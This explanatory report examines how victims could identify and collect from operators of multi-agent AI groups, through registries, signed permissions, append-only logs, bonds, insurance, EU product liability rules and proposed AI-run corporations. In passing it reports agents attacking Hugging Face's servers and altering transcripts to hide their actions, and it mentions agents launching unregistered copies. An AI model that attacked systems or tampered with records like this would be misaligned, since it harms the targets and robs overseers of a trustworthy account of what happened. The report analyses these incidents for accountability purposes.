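The surroundings are the hardest to restore. Investigators could not repeat the July attack on Hugging Face's live servers to find out which agents mattered, so they would need an isolated copy of those servers as they stood at the time. They would also need every agent that took part. If 20 operators had each supplied one agent, and each had a 90 per cent chance of having kept everything needed to restart it, investigators would have only about a 12 per cent chance of being able to restart the whole group.

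## Proposals for making agent groups identifiable and able to pay

Lawyers, computer scientists and governments have proposed recording who runs each agent and what it does, so that investigators have less to reconstruct. They have also proposed having operators set money aside before the agents start, so that victims have more to collect. Most of these proposals have not been put into practice, but the EU's new law on defective products covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

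### Identifiers, signed permissions and outside logs

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent in a market a permanent identifier that nobody can forge. A central directory would link each identifier to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner, and an agent without an identifier could not take part. The rule would also cover agents that other agents start, since an operator could otherwise avoid it by having a registered agent launch an unregistered one.

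The identifier relies on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The agent signs messages with a secret private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. An agent can also sign a permission for another agent that states what the second agent may do, how much it may spend and when the permission expires. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an agent that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. One copy may inspect the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.

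Suppose a furniture shop uses agent A, run by its accountants, to pay a supplier $40,000. A asks agent B, run by a second company, to look up the supplier's bank details and arrange the payment. B takes the details from a fraudster's forged email and tells agent C, run by a third company, to send the money. All three agents shut down within the hour. Ten days later, the supplier complains that it hasn't been paid.

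| What the shop needs to know | Without identifiers, permissions or outside logs | With all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran C? | The bank has only the network address of a rented server | The directory names C's operator |
| Who told C to pay? | C's operator has deleted its records | C's permission carries B's signature |
| Who told B to act? | The accountants' log shows only that A contacted some online service | B's permission carries A's signature |
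| Where did the wrong account number come from? | B's operator and C's operator can blame each other | The log holds the forged email and B's message to C |

The signatures would show who authorised the payment, but the shop would need the log to learn that B was deceived. The shop could then argue that B's operator should have made B check the details with the supplier. The permissions could also have limited the loss. If A's permission had capped the payment at $50,000, the bank would have refused to send $60,000.

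These records raise p in the formula for expected payment. If they raised it from 20 to 80 per cent, and B's operator could afford the whole loss, the shop's expected payment would rise from $8,000 to $32,000. If B's operator were a shell company with $500, the expected payment would rise from $100 to $400.

Tomašev and colleagues want a log that agents can add to but not delete from. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changed an old entry, the codes after it would no longer match. An agent could still write a false entry. It would help if the software around the agent automatically sent copies to an outside company, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered transcripts within their reach. Tomašev and colleagues also want the logs to include instructions, tool uses and the state of the surrounding systems. Zhu and Pu's results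 support recording this much detail.

The outside company would also have to keep the log long enough for an investigation. The EU's AI Act requires the firms involved to keep their own logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the 17-month search through three shell companies.

Most of the technology is already in use. Web browsers check signed certificates billions of times a day to confirm that websites are genuine. OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard, lets one online service give another limited permission. Current work mainly adapts such tools to agents. In September 2025 Google published its Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a "mandate" stating what an agent may buy. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. These efforts are voluntary,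 so they help a victim only if the operators chose to take part.

### Privacy, evasion and agents that vouch for themselves

The main objection to a directory is that a government or company could use it to track what people's agents buy, read and ask about. Europe's highest court rejected fully public ownership registers for a similar reason. Arbel and colleagues compare their system to a credit card. A shop can see that a card is valid, but the customer's details stay with the bank unless a court or investigator obtains them. An agent could likewise prove that it was registered without telling the shop whose agent it was.

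This reply is hard to reconcile with their proposal that a change of owner should take effect only after somebody records it publicly. Anyone who could look up the identifier would then learn the owner's name. Even a nameless identifier would let shops combine their records if an agent showed the same one everywhere. The registry could issue a different identifier for each shop and keep the list that connects them, but that list would be worth stealing. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central infrastructure and use it for their own purposes.

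Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary registration to fail. Operators who plan to do harm have little reason to register, some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to ask for its credentials. Arbel and colleagues propose requiring agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and requiring businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check could become jointly liable for the harm. A narrower version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

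Evidence from shell companies is discouraging, because nearly half of the formation agents that replied to the researchers did not ask for proper identification. Joint liability might make businesses more careful than those agents, because the businesses would owe money to the victim. Such liability would not have helped Hugging Face, whose attackers used stolen credentials and never sought to do business with it.

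Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, takes the opposite approach and proposes that agents create their own identities on a blockchain, without a human sponsor, and hold their own money. Xu argues that people cannot supervise millions of agents by hand, and that agents need a way to trade that does not depend on courts. An agent that wanted credit would offer its reputation as security. If it cheated, others could attach a permanent record of the cheating to its identity.

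But an agent can abandon an identity it issued to itself. Chameleon carriers at least had to pay an application fee for a new one. An agent whose good name would earn it another $5,000 also has little reason to protect that name when it could steal $40,000, and its loss of reputation would not compensate the victim. Xu's system protects customers better, because a smart contract would hold their payment until the agent proved it had done the work, but a stranger harmed by the agent would have no such contract.

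### Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents

Identifying an operator does not settle whether it must pay. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026 that treats the organisation deploying an agent as accountable for its behaviour. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can reach, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agents, and tell users what the agents can do. Organisations should also divide responsibility clearly among their staff and between themselves and their suppliers, including the developer.

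The framework is voluntary, so a company that intends to disappear can ignore it, and it gives victims no new right to sue. But officials can revise guidance faster than a statute, and a court deciding a negligence claim could use the framework as evidence of what a careful operator does. A company that follows the advice would also know, after an accident, who was supposed to be watching the agents.

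A manager named under Singapore's framework does not become personally liable, unlike an Australian director who receives a penalty notice. Naming a person can also produce another kind of stand-in, such as an employee who must approve 500 payments an hour. That employee has about seven seconds for each payment and could take the blame for one that nobody could have checked properly.

### The EU's list of people who must pay

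The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product does not have to show that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive also anticipates that the manufacturer may be hard to reach:

| Situation | Whom the injured person can claim from |
|---|---|
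| The manufacturer is in the EU | The manufacturer, or the maker of a component that caused the defect |
| The manufacturer is outside the EU | Also the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative |
| The EU has no importer or representative | Also the company that stores, packs or dispatches the product |
| The claimant cannot identify any of these in the EU | A distributor that fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month |

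Some online marketplaces are in the same position as distributors. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

A developer that sells a finished agent would normally be its manufacturer. If another company built the agent around the developer's model, the model could count as a component. An operator that only runs the agent is not on the list, but a business that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's liability.

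Importers and distributors, who may object to having to pay for defects they had no means of finding, can limit that risk. A distributor can avoid liability by naming its supplier, which gives it a reason to keep records and avoid suppliers who might vanish. An importer can ask for a guarantee before it agrees to sell the product. Britain's tax authority gained from a similar approach when it made online marketplaces liable for the VAT of overseas sellers.

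The directive also helps claimants who lack evidence. A court can order a defendant to disclose the evidence it has, such as a developer's transcripts. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

Many victims of an agent group would still get nothing under these rules. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they did not use professionally. Hugging Face and the furniture shop could not have claimed. A consumer who lost $40,000 to the same forged email could not claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time,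 though this will be harder to argue about escaping agents after July 2026.

If everyone who is liable is insolvent or has ceased to exist, the directive allows governments to pay victims from a compensation scheme, but does not require them to have one.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring claims against careless operators. Under the European Commission's September 2022 proposal, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The furniture shop's claim against B's operator would therefore depend on whichever country's ordinary law applied.

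### How large a bond would have to be

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should deposit a bond with a third party before it takes on a task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. The bond resembles the minimum level of assets that Shavell considered, except that the operator cannot spend the money while the agent is working.

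To guarantee that a successful claimant recovers everything, the bond has to cover whatever the operator could not pay:

bond = D − A

If an operator has $50,000 and its agents could cause $10 million of harm, the bond must be $9.95 million. With a $1 million bond, the victim could collect at most $1.05 million.

To deter a deliberate theft, a bond must be large enough that the operator expects to lose more than it gains. If the operator would keep the stolen money and has nothing else to lose, the bond must exceed the gain divided by the chance of losing the bond. For a theft of $40,000, that means more than $50,000 if the chance is 80 per cent, and more than $200,000 if it is 20 per cent. Good identifiers and logs therefore reduce the bond needed, because they raise the chance that a guilty operator loses it.

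The cost also depends on how long the money stays locked up. If capital costs 8 per cent a year, a bond of $9.95 million costs about $4,400 for the two days that a group works. But the victim may not discover the harm for months, and a bond released when the agents stopped would leave nothing for that victim. Holding the bond for a year would cost $796,000, which few small operators could afford.

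Someone also has to decide when an agent forfeits its bond. Ethereum, a large blockchain, already takes deposits from the computers that verify its transactions and confiscates part of a deposit if a computer signs two contradictory records. This works automatically because the signatures prove the offence, but deciding whether B should have trusted an email takes judgement. In the experiments on failed tasks, even good methods blamed the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, so an honest operator would want a right of appeal before losing $9.95 million. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges would also need protection from manipulation.

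Regulators could lower the cost of bonds by adapting the British system of tax deposits, which applies only to businesses with a worrying history. A short-lived agent group has no history, so a regulator could set the bond by its operator's record, if it has one. New operators would have to post a standard bond, or anyone could avoid a larger one by starting again under a new name.

### What insurers would need, and what they sell

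Insurance spreads the cost of harm across everyone insured. If a job has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm, the expected loss is $1,000, and an insurer could cover it for somewhat more. Tomašev and colleagues would make insurance a condition of entering a market, with higher premiums for agents with riskier roles and tasks. An insurer could refuse to cover an operator that kept no logs, which would enforce record-keeping without an inspector.

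The calculation assumes that accidents happen independently. An insurer that covered 10,000 such jobs would collect at least $10 million in premiums and expect one claim. But if the agents all ran on the same AI model, one flaw could cause accidents in 50 jobs at once and lead to $500 million in claims. Insurers can limit this risk by capping each policy and covering agents that run on different models. A cap of $1 million would protect the insurer, but the victim of a $10 million accident would recover only a tenth of the loss from the policy.

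Insurers also lack a long record of accidents from which to set prices. Supporters reply that common standards and compulsory incident reports would supply one. Building that record would take time, and premiums in the first years could be badly wrong.

Some specialist insurance for AI exists. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through the Lloyd's market in London that covers claims by third parties harmed when an AI tool performs badly. Mainstream insurers have been more cautious. Many American insurers use standard wording from Verisk, which since January 2026 has let them exclude harm connected with generative AI from general liability policies. An operator could therefore discover only after an accident that its ordinary policy does not cover its agents.

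No country appears to require insurance for AI agents in general. If one did, somebody would have to check that each policy was still in force, which company A failed to do in the construction example. A directory of agents could show whether each agent's operator had a current policy, and other agents could check this in less than a second before agreeing to work with that agent.

### A corporation run by agents

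An operator may take every reasonable precaution and still fail to predict what its agents do. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a supermarket employee who commits a murder. The law may punish a careless employer, but it also punishes the employee, who was best placed to prevent the crime. They argue that the law will need a similar way to influence agents directly. A court can do this only if it can tell which programs form one agent, which is hard when 17 copies share a goal.

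One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Identified people would own it, and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. The first agent in charge would receive a master key and could issue limited permissions to others. Anything done with a valid key or permission would count as the corporation's act, so the corporation could not avoid liability by blaming a junior agent, and a court would not need to know how many agents were involved.

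The corporation would also give agents something to lose. Agents need computing power to pursue any goal, and that costs money, so they could do less if a court fined the corporation. This would give them a reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents that want the same things. In one example, an agent wants to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy of it has been told to book one to Copenhagen. The first agent might let the copy compare the prices of cars to the airport, but not buy the ticket. Corporations whose agents misjudged one another would waste their money and close.

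This argument is weakest for short-lived groups of agents. A fine deters agents only if they will still need the money when the court collects it. A group that can finish its task in two days won't need the money in its account a year later. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to pass a test, so a corporate bank balance would have mattered to them only during the test.

Tomašev and colleagues also compare groups of agents to companies. Corporate law already makes a firm liable as a single entity, which they take as a sign that lawmakers could create something similar for groups of agents. The philosopher Christian List, whom Franklin and Rachman (2026) interviewed for *Q&A*, has long argued that some organisations are agents in their own right. In his view, a group qualifies if it represents its surroundings in some way, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue them.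 A crowd moving through a public space doesn't meet these conditions. The agents that shared a message board and divided up the attack on Hugging Face look more like an organisation than a crowd by this test.

List sees corporate liability as a way to fill a "responsibility gap", in which a group causes harm that nobody can trace to any individual. He doesn't assume the same solution will work for AI. A court can take a corporation's assets, but List leaves open what the equivalent punishment would be for a group of agents. Arbel and colleagues propose giving the group assets that a court could take.

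### The danger of a new kind of shell

Creating a new legal person can also help whoever controls it to hide. The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could already control companies in many countries, and that governments often could not tell which ones it controlled. If a country tightened its rules, such a company could move to a more lenient one. Because prison does not deter software, LoPucki expected its greatest advantage to be in crime, and favoured banning algorithms from running businesses.

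Arbel and colleagues reply that their corporation would have to disclose its human owners, which would expose people rather than hide them. Many American states let people form an ordinary company without naming its owners. Governments could discourage a move abroad by denying unregistered agents access to American markets and computing power.

Disclosure works only if the register lists the real owner. The listed owner of an algorithmic corporation could be a stand-in, like the man who became director of more than 400 British companies. The United States abandoned ownership reporting for its own companies after 14 months, so it has little recent experience of keeping such a register accurate.

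The money available to victims is a more serious problem. Arbel and colleagues would give the owners limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to adopt the new form. A victim could then collect only what the corporation owned, unless a court held the owners liable because they had underfunded the corporation, mixed its money with theirs or used it for fraud. The proposal would therefore raise p but could leave A close to zero. Arbel and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could impose unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

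They also doubt that operators would create a new corporation for every agent, because each would need registration and capital. They note that AT&T has not formed millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, but AT&T has a reputation to protect. British developers did form a company for each building, and a fee of a few hundred dollars would not deter someone who could steal $40,000 through each new corporation. Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring a bond from each corporation and letting courts collect from other corporations with the same owner, as they can under Britain's building liability orders.

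Argentina is considering a law of this kind. President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 that would create a type of company for businesses run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told senators in June that there was no reason to expect such companies to be less safe, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. The bill then stalled until the government's supporters revived the committee debate in August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026).

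Opponents make LoPucki's argument in plainer terms. Senator Daniel Bensusán warned that if such a company caused harm, there would be nobody to answer for it, according to the headline of La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026). ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reports that experts consulted by the news agency EFE called the plan a "laboratory of artificial impunity". In late September the proposal was still a bill.

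The bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). On this point it is stricter than the proposal by Arbel and colleagues. But a promoter can pay only what they own, so the organiser of a fraud could pay somebody with no savings to take the position.

### Reaching agents and operators without a full legal person

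*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving some agents only the legal duties and rights that solve a practical problem. It focuses especially on an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If such an agent harms someone, the victim has no operator to sue.

Leibo and colleagues base their proposal on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the claimant sues the ship itself. If nobody defends it, the court can sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues think a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

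Seizing the money could work if a bank or cryptocurrency exchange held it. Seizing the software would achieve less because, unlike a ship, an agent may have a hundred copies on other servers, and a program that anyone can copy would raise little at auction. Seizure suits a long-running agent with money in its account better than a group that has already stopped.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method for courts to decide which people were at fault without making AI a legal person. Two American states, Idaho and Utah, already forbid legal personhood for AI. A court would examine the goals the AI system pursued, what it could predict and the safeguards it had, as stand-ins for intention, foresight and reasonable care. The court would then draw a graph of how the agents, developers, operators and users had influenced one another, and use it to divide the blame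 among the people and companies.

In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's request was innocent. A court using this method might find that the developer had trained the agent to gather data regardless of the consequences and given it no safeguard against copying protected work, which would shift blame towards the developer. The same approach might have helped Hugging Face with the problem of intent, because a court could have considered what OpenAI's agents were set up to pursue and which safeguards the company had turned off.

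The substitution is weak because an agent may pursue a goal that nobody gave it, so its behaviour is uncertain evidence of what its operator intended. Mukherjee and Chang say their method is a way of examining evidence and does not treat the AI as guilty, but a court would still have to decide how much an agent's conduct reveals about the people behind it.

The method also doesn't increase the money a defendant has to pay damages, and it depends on records that somebody has kept. In the furniture shop's case, if B's operator had deleted its logs and nobody else had a copy, the graph would have a gap at the point where the wrong account number appeared.
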